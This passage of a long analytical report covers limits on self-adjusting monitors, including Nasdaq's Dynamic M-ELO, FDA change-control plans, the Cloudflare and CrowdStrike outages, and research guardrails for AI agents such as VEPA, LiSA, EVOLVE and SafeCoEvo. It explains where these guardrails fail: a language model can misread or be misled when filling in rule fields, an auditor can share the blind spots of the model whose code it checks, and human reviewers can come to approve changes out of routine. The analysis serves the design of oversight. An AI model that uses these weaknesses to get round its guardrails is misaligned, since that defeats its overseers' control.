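With a small bias, nearly all the benefit comes from letting the monitor choose, and the cap reduces the remaining error by only 13%. With a large bias, a monitor with no cap has almost twice the error of a fixed threshold. The cap prevents this, but the monitor spends most of its time at the cap and does only about 10% better than a fixed threshold. Correcting the performance score would help far more, since reducing b from 0.4 to 0.1 cuts the error under the best cap by almost 90%.

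A lower bound is useless in this example because the monitor never sets the value too low. It would be useful for a monitor whose score rewards catching breaches but doesn't penalize false alerts.

### When the firm doesn't know the bias

To choose the cap, the firm has to know b, and it usually doesn't. Suppose it assumes that b is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but b is really 0.4. The average squared error is then about 0.102, which is worse than with a fixed threshold. If it instead sets the cap at 0.6 when b is really 0.1, the error is about 0.027, which is three times the error with the right cap but a third of the error with a fixed threshold.

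A cap that is too tight is therefore the safer mistake here. If b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, the best cap is about 0.71, which is closer to the best cap for a bias of 0.4 than to the one for 0.1.

The firm may also be wrong about the direction of the monitor's bias. If the monitor's target is 0.4 too low, it would never set a threshold above 0.6 anyway, so a cap of 0.6 has no effect. A firm that isn't sure whether its monitor's target is too high or too low needs both a cap and a floor.

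How often the monitor hits its cap gives some evidence about b. With a cap of 0.9, the monitor would hit it in 20% of months if b were 0.1 and in 50% if b were 0.4. But it would also hit the cap often during a run of months when the right threshold was high, so the firm needs evidence from outside the monitor to tell whether the cause is a large b or a high right threshold.

The example also assumes that the monitor estimates the right threshold without error. If its estimates contain random errors, the average square of those errors adds to the firm's loss under full freedom. With large enough errors, a fixed threshold would be better even if b were zero. This is a concern for a bank's monitor because its feedback is one-sided.

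### Nasdaq's adjustable waiting time

The US stock exchange Nasdaq lets a learning system choose a waiting time that the exchange then enforces. The SEC approved the arrangement in September 2023, after two rounds of public comment (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment*, 2023).

The waiting time applies to Midpoint Extended Life Orders, or M-ELOs. Large investors worry that a faster trader will trade with them an instant before the price moves against them. An M-ELO is hidden, is priced halfway between the best bid and the best offer in the US market, and can't trade until it has waited. It trades only with other M-ELOs, though one variant can also trade with certain ordinary orders that have waited as long.

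Nasdaq introduced the order type in 2018 with a wait of half a second. In 2020, it cut the wait to 10 milliseconds, after calculating from past trades that this would worsen prices by only about a thousandth of one percent on average. Some users still found the wait too long at times. A shorter wait gives enough protection when prices are steady but not when they are volatile, so no single figure is right all the time.

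Nasdaq therefore trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the results. The training used a simulation built from early 2022 data for 380 securities. The aim was to raise the fill rate (the share of orders that trade) and reduce mark-outs (how far the price moves against an investor after a trade). In the simulation, fill rates were 20.3% higher and mark-outs 11.4% lower than with the fixed 10 milliseconds.

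The arrangement is called Dynamic M-ELO, and a trading day goes like this:

1. At 9:30 a.m., the wait is 1.25 milliseconds for every security.
2. Every 30 seconds, the model examines recent trading in each security. It keeps that security's wait the same, or raises or lowers it by 0.25 or 0.5 milliseconds.
3. In normal conditions, the wait can't go below 0.25 milliseconds or above 2.5.
4. If prices become extraordinarily unstable, the wait jumps to 12 milliseconds for at least three quarters of a second.

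A new wait also applies to orders that are already waiting, so that a later order can't overtake an earlier one.

The model makes 779 decisions for each security over a six-and-a-half-hour day. M-ELO covered 6,257 securities in the 2022 data, which would come to almost 4.9 million decisions a day. Nobody could approve them one by one, and most would be out of date before anyone had read them.

The limits on step size slow the model down only briefly. From the morning's starting point of 1.25 milliseconds, it can reach the lowest wait in one minute and the highest in a minute and a half. The step limits prevent sudden jumps, while the range caps how far the model can eventually move the wait. Because the wait resets each morning, one day's changes don't carry over to the next.

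The 12-millisecond wait is a fallback for when the model may be unreliable. It applies when prices are unstable, when trading resumes after a halt, or when the system receives no signal from the model about whether to change the wait. It is longer than the old fixed wait, so during a failure investors get more protection but trade slightly more slowly. Citigroup's order screen did nothing comparable when a data feed failed in 2022.

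A fixed formula updates one of the fallback's settings daily. To decide whether prices are unstable, the system compares how far the midpoint price has moved in the last three seconds with a threshold. The formula sets this threshold so that about 1% of the previous day would have counted as unstable. In an example from the order, a stock's price moves by 5 cents and its threshold is 3 cents, so the fallback starts. After a very turbulent day, the threshold would be higher, so it would take a larger movement to start the fallback.

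### What Nasdaq can change without asking

Nasdaq retrains the model every week while the market is closed, starting from the existing version. Retraining changes how much weight the model gives to each of 142 kinds of data, such as how much prices have varied and how many participants are placing sell orders. If the new version would do worse on the two goals, Nasdaq keeps the old one. Since each version is compared only with the one before it, a series of small changes could still add up to a large one.

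| Nasdaq can do this alone | Nasdaq needs the SEC's approval first |
|---|---|
| Change the wait within the range | Change the range, the size of the steps or how often they occur |
| Change the weight given to each kind of data | Add or remove a kind of data |
| Put a retrained model into service | Change the goals used to judge a retrained model |
| Recalculate the instability threshold each day | Change the procedure for starting or ending the 12-millisecond wait |

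The SEC reasoned that the weekly changes in weights are "reasonably and fairly implied" by the approved rule. This offers one way to tell tuning from rule changes. Changing an exchange's waiting time would normally be a rule change, because the waiting time is part of the rule. Here, the approved rule sets a range, so the SEC approved every wait within it in advance.

The SEC also relied on Nasdaq's promise to keep a copy of every version of the model and provide it to the SEC on request. Nasdaq also promised to alert traders before introducing a version that it expects to raise or lower fill rates or mark-outs by 10% or more. The SEC relied on this too, and on Nasdaq's promise to publish regular statistics on how the orders perform, including how often the wait changes for heavily and lightly traded securities.

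### Objections to the arrangement

The most persistent critic was R. T. Leuchtkafer, who sent the SEC four letters before the approval. Leuchtkafer complained, among other things, that outsiders couldn't understand how the model worked. Joseph Saluzzi, a partner at Themis, shared this concern and asked Nasdaq to publish the full list of data. Nasdaq published the list and rewrote it in plainer language after Leuchtkafer called it vague and confusing.

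The SEC conceded that the complete details of the model were, for most purposes, "not readily intelligible", and that predicting a particular wait would be immensely difficult. It approved the model anyway, largely because the model can't go outside its fixed limits, whatever it learns.

This is a good reply for a single number with a narrow range. In normal conditions, there are only ten possible waits, and an investor can decide whether all ten are acceptable without knowing how the model chooses between them. The reply also answers part of the earlier objection about accountability, because a bank officer who can't explain a retrained model could still sign a statement that it never sets a threshold above $8,000.

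Leuchtkafer also argued that Nasdaq was exercising discretion over its customers' orders. Under US law, a broker may use judgment in handling an order, but an exchange has to follow "established, non-discretionary methods". Leuchtkafer pointed out that the same order in the same market conditions could wait for different lengths of time in May and August, because the model had been retrained in between.

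Nasdaq replied that the model can't deviate from its algorithm, and that exchanges already use randomized timers in some situations. The SEC agreed that the method was non-discretionary, since Nasdaq fixes the model's procedures before each trading day and they stay the same until the next retraining. That settles the legal question, but it doesn't contradict Leuchtkafer's observation, because the exact rule for choosing a wait changes from week to week and Nasdaq doesn't publish the model's weights.

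Nasdaq also ran simulations to test whether the model would favour some firms. The firms responsible for more than 95% of M-ELO activity would all have benefited. When Leuchtkafer asked about the rest, Nasdaq tested those too. Results varied more among these small users, but each would have had the same or a better fill rate.

The SEC also considered whether traders could manipulate the wait. Nasdaq said this would be difficult because the model responds to market-wide conditions, not to what participants do with M-ELOs. Nasdaq's list of the model's data partly contradicts this, since it includes the number of participants placing M-ELO sell orders and the number of M-ELO bids left waiting. Nasdaq's better argument, which the SEC found reasonable, was that manipulation would cost more than it could earn. M-ELOs made up only about 0.12% of the value of US share trading in July 2023, and a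 trader would have to influence many kinds of data at once to change a wait by a fraction of a millisecond.

### Results since the approval

Basar (2024) reports in *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type* that Nasdaq finished introducing Dynamic M-ELO in the second quarter of 2024. Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, said that trading volume in the order type had risen by 20% and that fill rates had improved by 20%, almost exactly what the simulation predicted. Friedman gave no figure for mark-outs, which measure the protection the wait is meant to provide. Fill rates could rise just because the waits are shorter, so the 20% improvement doesn't show that investors are as well protected as before.

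Friedman also described Dynamic M-ELO as premium-priced, so Nasdaq presumably earns more when more of these orders trade. In the terms of delegation theory, any bias probably favours short waits, and the lower bound of 0.25 milliseconds matters more than the upper one. Nasdaq proposed both bounds after experimenting with different ranges, and even the longest normal wait is only a quarter of the old one. Investors are protected because the SEC had to approve the range, the model has to factor in mark-outs as well as fill rates, and nobody has to use the order type.

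Basar adds that Nasdaq constantly fine-tunes "the data points and their weightings". Nasdaq can change the weightings on its own, but it would need the SEC's approval to change which data the model uses. The phrase may just be a loose description of retraining, but it shows how easily people can blur the SEC's precise distinction between changing the weightings and changing the data.

The order type was still in use in 2026. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2026) allows Nasdaq to trade shares 23 hours a day on weekdays, but the exchange will reject M-ELOs during the new overnight session. The model therefore won't set waits at night, when there is usually less trading.

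### Applying the same limits to a compliance monitor

Dynamic M-ELO enforces its rule by making every order wait, so it never has to determine whether a trader has broken a rule. This makes it much easier to supervise than a bank's monitor, for three reasons.

Nasdaq can see what happened to every order, including how the price moved afterwards. A bank, by contrast, learns little about the deposits it didn't flag, so a threshold that is too high can seem to be working.

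A badly chosen wait also does little damage. An investor misses a trade or gets a slightly worse price, and the model can correct the wait 30 seconds later. But a threshold left too high for a year could let a laundering network move millions of dollars.

Finally, Nasdaq can publish its limits without making them useless. If a bank announced that its filter would never flag deposits below $6,000, people who split their deposits to avoid detection would deposit $5,900 at a time. The bank would have to show its limits to examiners and keep them secret from customers.

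The basic design can still work for a filter with a numerical threshold. Suppose the compliance officer lets the monitor move the filter's lower limit between $6,000 and $8,000, by at most $250 a month, and has it return to $7,000 if its data fails. The officer is approving every setting in that range, so he or she should test the extremes before approving it. In the earlier example, raising the lower limit from $7,000 to $8,000 let three known structurers through. If that is unacceptable, the range is too wide, even if the monitor would rarely go that high.

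At the other end, the bank has no verdicts on deposits between $6,000 and $7,000, because the filter never flagged them. Analysts would have to review a sample of them to find out how many alerts the lower setting would produce and how many of those would be real.

These two tests cover every setting in between. Raising the lower limit can only remove alerts, so the $8,000 setting misses the most and the $6,000 setting creates the most work. The officer can also cover ten independent filters with two tests, one with all ten at their most lenient and one with all ten at their strictest. This doesn't work if the filters affect each other. At U.S. Bank, an alert blocked further alerts on that account for 90 days, so a stricter filter could have set off a minor alert that hid a serious one.

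### Advance permission to retrain a model

Limits on numeric settings don't help much when a monitor retrains itself to decide which events are breaches. A guardrail's threshold may stay at 0.8 while retraining changes any event's score from 0.9 to 0.1. Retraining has no most lenient version that could be tested beforehand, so advance permission has to cover how the monitor may retrain and what results each new version must achieve.

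US law already allows this for medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer has to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

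In guidance finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks for three things in such plans for AI devices. The first is a description of the specific changes, including whether software will implement them automatically or a person will be involved. The second is a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version has to pass and how users will receive it. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks. A company whose software detects fractures in X-rays might, for example, get permission to retrain it for another make of scanner, provided it still finds a stated share of fractures in a set of test images. The company couldn't use the plan to add cancer diagnosis, because the changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

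The law also limits what later devices can be compared with. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. This prevents a long series of permitted updates from becoming the new standard without FDA review. Nasdaq's weekly test has no such fixed baseline, though its range gives some protection against accumulated changes.

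A similar plan for a guardrail could let it retrain on new ways of disguising forbidden requests, as long as it passes tests on old and new attacks and on harmless requests. Adding a new forbidden subject would need separate approval. Sangfor's system comes close to this division, but it allows each new version to lose up to five points on an earlier threat. An FDA-style plan would more naturally set a minimum score that no version could fall below, however many updates preceded it.

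The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a briefer provision, Article 43(4), for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Before selling a system that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, and a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later inputs.

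The exception is weaker than the FDA's version in one important way. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the assessment itself, rather than an outside body. A company that wants freedom to change its system can therefore decide how much freedom is acceptable. Market surveillance authorities can examine the documentation later, but the provider doesn't need their approval first.

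Many compliance monitors fall outside these provisions. The Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring, but a system that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour at work can be high-risk. The 2024 text set most high-risk requirements to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

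British bank supervisors set out how banks should manage the risks of their models, including models that recalibrate themselves, instead of relying on a list of changes approved in advance. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The Authority expects these banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff validate them, and monitor how they perform in use. A named senior manager must be responsible for the whole framework.

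SS1/23 lets each bank decide how far a model may recalibrate before someone has to review it. A bank can therefore set wide limits for models whose mistakes are found quickly and narrow limits for the rest. It could also choose limits that suit its budget, as U.S. Bank did with its alert caps, and its supervisors might not find out until they next examined the model.

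## Separating the power to propose a rule from the power to put it into force

A monitor that stays within its change limits can still produce a faulty rule, and automatic distribution can put that rule on every machine within minutes. One remedy is separation of duties, in which the monitor writes rules but a different program or person has the power to activate them. This step delays new rules, which is a drawback when attackers move fast. Two large outages show what can happen when the step is left out or done badly.

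### Two updates that failed everywhere at once

Cloudflare's network carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites. One Cloudflare product scores each visit by how likely it is to come from a bot, using a file that lists the features the scoring model uses. In 2025, a database query regenerated this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to its whole network so that the scores could keep up with new kinds of bot.

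Cloudflare's post-mortem on its outage of 18 November 2025 traces the failure to a change in database access permissions. The query that generated the feature file for Cloudflare's scoring software didn't specify which part of the database to read. Once engineers had widened the permissions, the query found a second copy of the same information and listed features twice. The software normally used about 60 features, so its limit of 200 had seemed ample, but the new file exceeded it. The software had no fallback for an oversized file and crashed, and the program that passes visitors' requests to websites failed with it.

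| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' websites start returning errors |
| 11:31 | An automatic test detects the problem |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation and distribution of new files |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally again |

The diagnosis took hours partly because the new permissions had reached only some of the database's servers. Every five minutes the query could produce a good file or a bad one, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. An older version of the program, which some customers still used, kept running but gave every visit a score of zero, so sites that blocked likely bots turned away real people.

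CrowdStrike sells software that watches companies' computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out new detection patterns for Windows machines. One pattern compared 21 pieces of information about an event, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By Microsoft's estimate, it affected 8.5 million computers, many of which needed repair by hand.

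CrowdStrike checked its patterns before release, but its validation program also wrongly assumed that the software supplied 21 pieces of information, so it passed the faulty pattern. Earlier patterns of this type had accepted anything in the 21st position, which kept the mistake hidden. According to CrowdStrike's review of the incident, the company released the new patterns because it trusted the validator and the earlier releases had gone well.

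In both cases, the change began with people rather than with a monitor revising its own rule. People altered the database on which Cloudflare ran an unchanged query, and CrowdStrike's staff wrote the faulty pattern. A self-revising monitor would still need the same kind of distribution channel and would probably use it more often.

Both companies added checks. Cloudflare promised to inspect files it generates itself as strictly as those from customers, and to build more switches for turning a feature off across the network. Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, another change reached the whole network within seconds and caused 25 minutes of errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. Cloudflare then said it would release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software. CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and the validator, and made its software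 check how many values it had before reading one. It also began releasing patterns in stages and gave customers some control over when they receive them.

Staged release means sending an update to a small group of machines and continuing only if they stay healthy. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million, and it could have noticed the problem within a few minutes. But this works because a crash is obvious. If an update made a bank's monitor stop flagging restaurants, every machine would still look healthy, so the health check would not stop the release.

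### How VEPA checks a rule before using it

A check on the content of a rule has to look at the decisions it makes. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, describe a guardrail for AI agents that writes its own rules but can't activate them just by writing them. It works like this:

1. A language model converts each action by the agent into a record with eight fields, such as the type of data, the recipient and whether anyone authorized the action. Each field takes its values from a fixed list, which includes "unknown".
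2. The active rules allow the action, refuse it, or don't apply. If none applies, a language model can judge the action instead.
3. After each batch of actions, the system receives the right answers for half of them. A stronger language model reads the mistakes and proposes edits to the rules, with up to 30 proposals per round.
4. A conventional program called the verifier rejects any proposal that contains a malformed rule, such as one naming a field that doesn't exist, or two rules that conflict. It sends the reason back to the language model.
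5. The system scores the surviving versions on how well they repair the mistakes and how well they preserve earlier correct decisions. It picks the version whose weaker score is highest.
6. Each rule in that version stays inactive until enough past cases support it. If later cases contradict it, the system can deactivate it again.

The language model can add, delete, or rewrite a rule, split a broad rule into narrower ones, or merge rules that give the same decision. For example, it might split a rule that blocks all e-mail to outsiders into one that blocks sending them confidential data and one that allows sending them public data.

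Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a rule that blocks sending confidential data to anyone outside the organization. Suppose the language model also proposes a rule that allows any message the user has authorized. Each rule sounds sensible, but if the user tells the agent to send a confidential contract to an outside lawyer, the first rule blocks the message and the second allows it. The verifier can find this conflict even if nobody has ever sent such a message. Every condition restricts a field to certain values, so two rules can apply to the same action exactly when every field has at least one value that both accept. Here, both rules apply to an action with confidential data, an external recipient and the user's authorization, so the verifier rejects the pair.

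The language model could fix this by limiting the first rule to messages the user hasn't authorized, or by limiting the second to recipients inside the organization. The verifier would accept either version, but the lawyer gets the contract only under the first. The right answers from past cases might show which version is better. If none of those cases involved an authorized message to an outsider, the system has no way to determine this.

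The tests used recorded agent actions from three public collections. On a mixture of all three, VEPA reached an F1 score of 0.86 after ten rounds, compared with 0.80 for the best rival. (F1 here runs from 0 to 1 and is averaged over allowed and refused actions.) VEPA's updates turned 3.8% of previously correct decisions into mistakes, compared with 8.5% for that rival. These comparisons cover only actions to which VEPA's active rules applied, which could favour it, but VEPA also led when every action was counted, with a language model judging the remaining ones.

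Nguyen and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the verifier, the final F1 score fell by 0.13. Without the evidence requirement, so that every verified rule took effect immediately, it fell by only 0.03. The requirement probably improves the accuracy of the active rules by more than that, because the test counted any action that no active rule covered as a mistake. Activating every verified rule immediately covers more actions, which raises the score and partly offsets the loss from the additional bad rules.

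### How much evidence a rule needs

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that turns users' reports of mistakes into general rules in plain English. The guardrail shows a general rule to the language model that makes the decisions only if the evidence for the rule is strong enough. This test distinguishes a rule that has been right 100 times out of 100 from one that has been right in its only case so far, even though both have perfect records.

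The test starts by assuming that a new rule's reliability, meaning the chance that it is right about the next case, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the true reliability is r, the chance of n confirmations in a row is rⁿ, so a long run makes low values of r less plausible. After n confirmations and no contradictions, the probability that r lies below some value x is xⁿ⁺¹. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lower bound:

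x = 0.05^(1/(n+1))

The true reliability then has only a 5% chance of being below x. The table also shows how often a mediocre rule would reach the same point by luck.

| Confirmations, with no contradictions | 5% lower bound on reliability | Chance that a rule that is wrong one time in ten gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 35% |
| 13 | 0.81 | 25% |
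| 58 | 0.95 | 0.2% |

The bound doesn't pass 0.95 until the 58th confirmation. LiSA sets the threshold at 0.55, which a rule passes after five confirmations, or after about seven if one case has contradicted it. Kim and colleagues call this a cautious starting point and advise firms to set their own threshold based on the quality of their feedback and how serious each kind of mistake is.

The test matters most when feedback is unreliable. When Kim and colleagues flipped each reported label to the wrong answer with 20% probability, LiSA still had an F1 score of 0.917. Without the test, it scored 0.854, not far above the 0.818 of a guardrail that never learned. Filtering rules by their plain success rate gave 0.883, because a rule with one correct result and no errors still passed. With correct labels, removing the test lowered the average score only from 0.962 to 0.959, though results varied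 more from run to run.

Unlike these random errors, a real firm's errors are often systematic. If an analyst clears every restaurant without looking, the verdicts will match, and a rule that exempts restaurants will quickly gain confirmations. Counting confirmations helps only if the cases are reasonably independent and the people labelling them have examined them.

VEPA uses a similar calculation but requires less certainty. It activates a rule when the median estimate of its error rate is 5% or lower, which takes 13 confirmations with no contradictions, about 32 with one, and about 51 with two. With 13 confirmations and no contradictions, there is still about a 49% chance that the true error rate is above 5%. Nguyen and colleagues chose this setting so that the system could learn from sparse feedback. VEPA can require stronger evidence for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse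 them, although the experiments used the same setting for both.

VEPA's confirmation counts also overstate the evidence for a rule, because they can include the cases that prompted it. If the language model writes a rule to fit 13 past mistakes, the rule will be right about all 13. The system also rechecks every rule as feedback comes in, which gives a mediocre rule repeated chances to pass by luck. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest counting only cases that arrive after the rule is written, or older ones that the model wasn't given.

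That would make the evidence much better, but slow to collect. If a rule applies to two cases a month and people label half of them, collecting 58 confirmations takes almost five years. A rule against a new attack may be useless by then. For rare events, a firm has to test the rule on invented cases, accept weaker evidence, or ask someone who understands the attack.

### Who releases the change

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-updating guardrail that divides the work differently. The system, called EVOLVE, writes small programs to check an agent's actions. It might write one that checks whether a payment is going to a recognized account. If it already has a similar program, it merges the two. It then runs the result in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do damage, and a language model called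 the auditor inspects the code for ten types of security flaw. The auditor gets up to three attempts to repair a flawed program, and EVOLVE discards any program that still fails.

On average, more than 20% of the first drafts had security flaws, so a guardrail can easily introduce new ways to attack the system it protects. The audit removed most of these flaws. The share of flawed programs fell from about 45% to 8% for programming tasks with one language model, and from 16% to 2% for financial tasks with another.

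The paper calls the audit independent, but the same language model writes and audits the programs, with different instructions for each task. A mistake the model doesn't recognize could get past both steps, as happened at CrowdStrike, where the validator shared the assumption behind the faulty pattern. The ten types of flaw concern the security of the code, so a program could have none of them and still block the wrong payments.

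*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) updates a guardrail at two speeds. After every task, the system can revise five sets of written material: general safety instructions, lessons from past tasks, procedures for recurring problems, permissions for risky actions, and a "guard policy" on how to act on the guard's verdicts. The guard is a separate AI model that judges whether an action is safe. The system retrains it only after hundreds of tasks. Revisions can affect only later tasks, so the system can't rewrite the policy for a task in progress.

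Cheng and colleagues chose among successive versions of the retrained guard by testing them on 200 tasks that it hadn't trained on. Unsafe outcomes fell from 18.5% to 6.6% by the thirteenth pass through the training data, then rose again even though the training loss stayed low, so releasing the last version would have been a mistake. The policy for acting on the guard's verdicts can matter as much as the guard itself. Changing that policy from "block whatever the guard calls unsafe" to "ask the user first" lets the agent do more, even though the guard's verdicts stay the same.

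Over the full run of 1,024 tasks, revising the written material reduced unsafe outcomes from 28% to 18%, and retraining the guard reduced them to 14%. The share of tasks the agent completed rose from 44% to 76%. On a separate set of 300 test tasks, unsafe outcomes fell from 57 with the original system to 23 with the updated one.

Of the 300 tasks, 200 involved deliberate attacks, and unsafe outcomes on these fell from 40 to none after the first update. On the other 100, which tested ordinary safety, unsafe outcomes rose from 17 to 23. The increase of six could be chance, and further retraining of the guard brought the number back to 17. But a release test based only on the total would have passed the first update, and no one would have noticed that it might have made ordinary tasks less safe.

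Uber's Persona Guardrail has the strictest release procedure of these systems. Besides barring the program that proposes changes from approving them, Pal and colleagues have it work on a draft copy and don't let it alter the labels on test cases. A draft then goes through several steps:

1. Uber tests it on cases that the proposing program hasn't seen. They include clear-cut cases that every version must get right, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample of live traffic. The draft has to meet preset standards on all three groups.
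2. A person who didn't propose the change reviews it.
3. The draft runs on live traffic in shadow mode, which is much like detect mode. Staff examine the cases where it disagrees with the current policy.
4. The draft starts making real decisions for a limited share of traffic. If something goes wrong, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the old policy.

Uber releases exactly the version it tested, because later edits to the draft don't affect the copy going through these steps. It also keeps near-identical messages, and messages from the same attack, together, either in the examples the proposing program learns from or in the test. Otherwise the program could learn from one copy of an attack and pass the test by recognizing another. A cap on the number of examples from any one source makes it harder for one person to steer the policy by sending thousands of messages.

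| System | What it can change | Checks before release | Who or what activates the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEPA | Formal rules | Verifier, past cases, evidence count | Software, once the evidence is sufficient |
| LiSA | Rules in plain English | Evidence count for general rules | Software, once the evidence is sufficient |
| EVOLVE | Small checking programs | Sandbox, then an AI audit of the code | Software, once the audit passes |
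| SafeCoEvo | Written material and the guard model | Validation tasks for the guard model | Software for the written material; the researchers chose the guard version |
| Persona Guardrail | Lists of what an agent may and may not do | Unseen cases, shadow mode, limited rollout | A person must approve |

The first four come from experiments, mostly on recorded or simulated tasks, where a bad rule harms nobody. Persona Guardrail handles live customers. Uber reports that it blocks less than 1% of legitimate messages and allows less than 2% of those it should block. Uber hasn't published a comparison with a looser procedure, so those figures don't show how much each step contributes.

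### What a verifier cannot check

VEPA's verifier proves that no two rules contradict each other, but a consistent set of rules can still enforce the wrong policy. For example, a single rule that allows everything has no conflicts. The evidence requirement is supposed to catch such rules, and often it will, but that depends on which past cases are included.

Suppose a bank considers the permanent exemption for the car wash after five years of monthly false alerts. The rule would have 60 confirmations, no contradictions and a lower bound just above 0.95. It would also conflict with no other rule and would preserve every earlier decision. But the bank was watching the car wash throughout that time, so the confirmations are weak evidence of what the owner would do after learning that the bank had stopped.

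Once the exemption is active, the bank also stops getting the evidence that could reverse it. In the experiments, VEPA received the right answers for a random half of all actions, including those it had allowed, so later cases could contradict a rule. A bank gets feedback only on the deposits it flags, so the car wash's record would stay perfect unless someone also checked a sample of unflagged deposits.

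A verifier also assumes the facts it receives are correct. In VEPA, a language model fills in the eight fields, and it can misread an action or be misled by a message. If it records an outside address as internal, the rule about confidential data doesn't apply, and the guardrail may allow the message without breaking any of its rules. Nguyen and colleagues say their guarantees cover only what happens after this step.

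No combination of edits can express a distinction that the fields don't include. Suppose the organization wants to treat former employees differently from other outsiders, but the recipient field has no value for former employees. In such cases, VEPA's language model is instructed to propose the best edit it can and explain what the fields can't distinguish. That explanation is most useful if it reaches a person who can add a new value.

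### Where human approval helps and where it becomes routine

A person can help most when the available checks can't choose between two acceptable rules. In the case of the outside lawyer's contract, both repairs are consistent, so the organization has to decide whether a user's authorization is enough. When a change trades one kind of mistake for another, someone also has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. When Pal and colleagues added a list of forbidden requests to their list of allowed ones, the share of bad messages that the guardrail let through fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the share of legitimate messages it blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. They concluded that the shorter version was better.

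That conclusion depends on how common bad messages are. If half of all messages were bad, roughly as in the test, the added list would be worthwhile whenever missing a bad message did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as blocking a good one. If only one message in 100 were bad, a miss would have to do about 170 times as much harm. Software can calculate these figures, but someone has to say how much harm each kind of mistake does.

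People also know things that the labelled cases leave out. A compliance officer may know that the car wash has just been sold, or that the analyst who cleared its deposits was clearing everything that month. This knowledge is most valuable for exemptions, for rules about rare but serious events, and for any change to the fields or the guard policy, because past cases provide the weakest evidence for those decisions.

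Human approval is a much weaker safeguard when a reviewer sees a steady stream of small, well-tested changes that are almost all fine. Approval can then become as routine as it did with Claude Code's permission prompts or the signed validations at U.S. Bank. CrowdStrike's experience suggests that trust in an automatic check can make a company less careful too, since a run of successful releases made further testing seem unnecessary. A better validator could even make a reviewer less careful, because fewer bad proposals would reach the reviewer.

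A firm can greatly reduce the number of rules a person must approve by asking for approval just before the rules take effect. VEPA's language model may write 30 proposals in a round, but only one version remains after verification and scoring, and only some of its rules ever get enough evidence to take effect. The person approving them would also see the cases for and against each rule. Rules that pass every test and don't change the outcome of any known case could take effect without individual approval, provided that the firm releases them in stages and can withdraw them.

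Urgent rules need a different process. If a new attack is under way, waiting for 13 confirmations could allow 13 attacks to succeed. The firm could let the monitor immediately activate a narrow blocking rule on a small share of traffic, have the rule expire after a day or so, and require a person's approval to extend it. A rule that exempts someone is rarely this urgent, because waiting usually leads only to a few more false alerts.

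The firm should also check whether its reviewers still read proposals carefully. A bank could test them by planting bad proposals, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command in its testers' sessions. For example, it could occasionally submit an exemption for a customer known to split transactions to avoid reporting, and block that exemption from going live. If reviewers approve most of these, the bank should send them fewer proposals or give them more time, and it shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard until they catch more of the planted ones.

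## Policy drift and how it arises

Policy drift is a gap between the rule as enforced and the rule as intended that grows without anyone deciding it should. It can happen even when each change a monitor makes passes every check. Suppose people who know what a rule should cover review 1,000 events every quarter. If they disagree with the monitor about 20 events in the spring and 60 in the autumn, and nobody chose that change, the monitor is drifting.

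A gap counts as drift only if it changes over time and nobody chose it. A guardrail that misses 17% of dangerous actions both this year and next is inaccurate, but it isn't drifting. U.S. Bancorp's alert caps don't count either, however much money laundering they hid, because somebody chose them.

### Other kinds of drift

Data scientists, engineers and political scientists each use the word "drift" for something slightly different.

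| Term | What changes | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Concept drift | The conduct, so that the old signs of a breach no longer fit | Launderers move from cash deposits to a payment app |
| Configuration drift | The settings, which depart from an approved standard | One branch's filter still has a temporary limit of $9,000, when the bank's standard is $7,000 |
| Drift in political science | The effect of a policy whose text stays the same | Inflation makes the $10,000 cash report cover smaller and smaller sums |
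| Policy drift | The gap between the enforced rule and the intended one | The monitor gradually stops flagging restaurants, although the rule covers them |

An engineer can find configuration drift by comparing the current settings with the approved ones. That comparison misses policy drift if the monitor makes every change through an approved process, such as scheduled retraining. Concept drift often causes policy drift, but either can happen alone. Launderers' new methods don't cause policy drift if the monitor keeps up with them, and a monitor that learns from its own wrong decisions can drift even if those methods never change.

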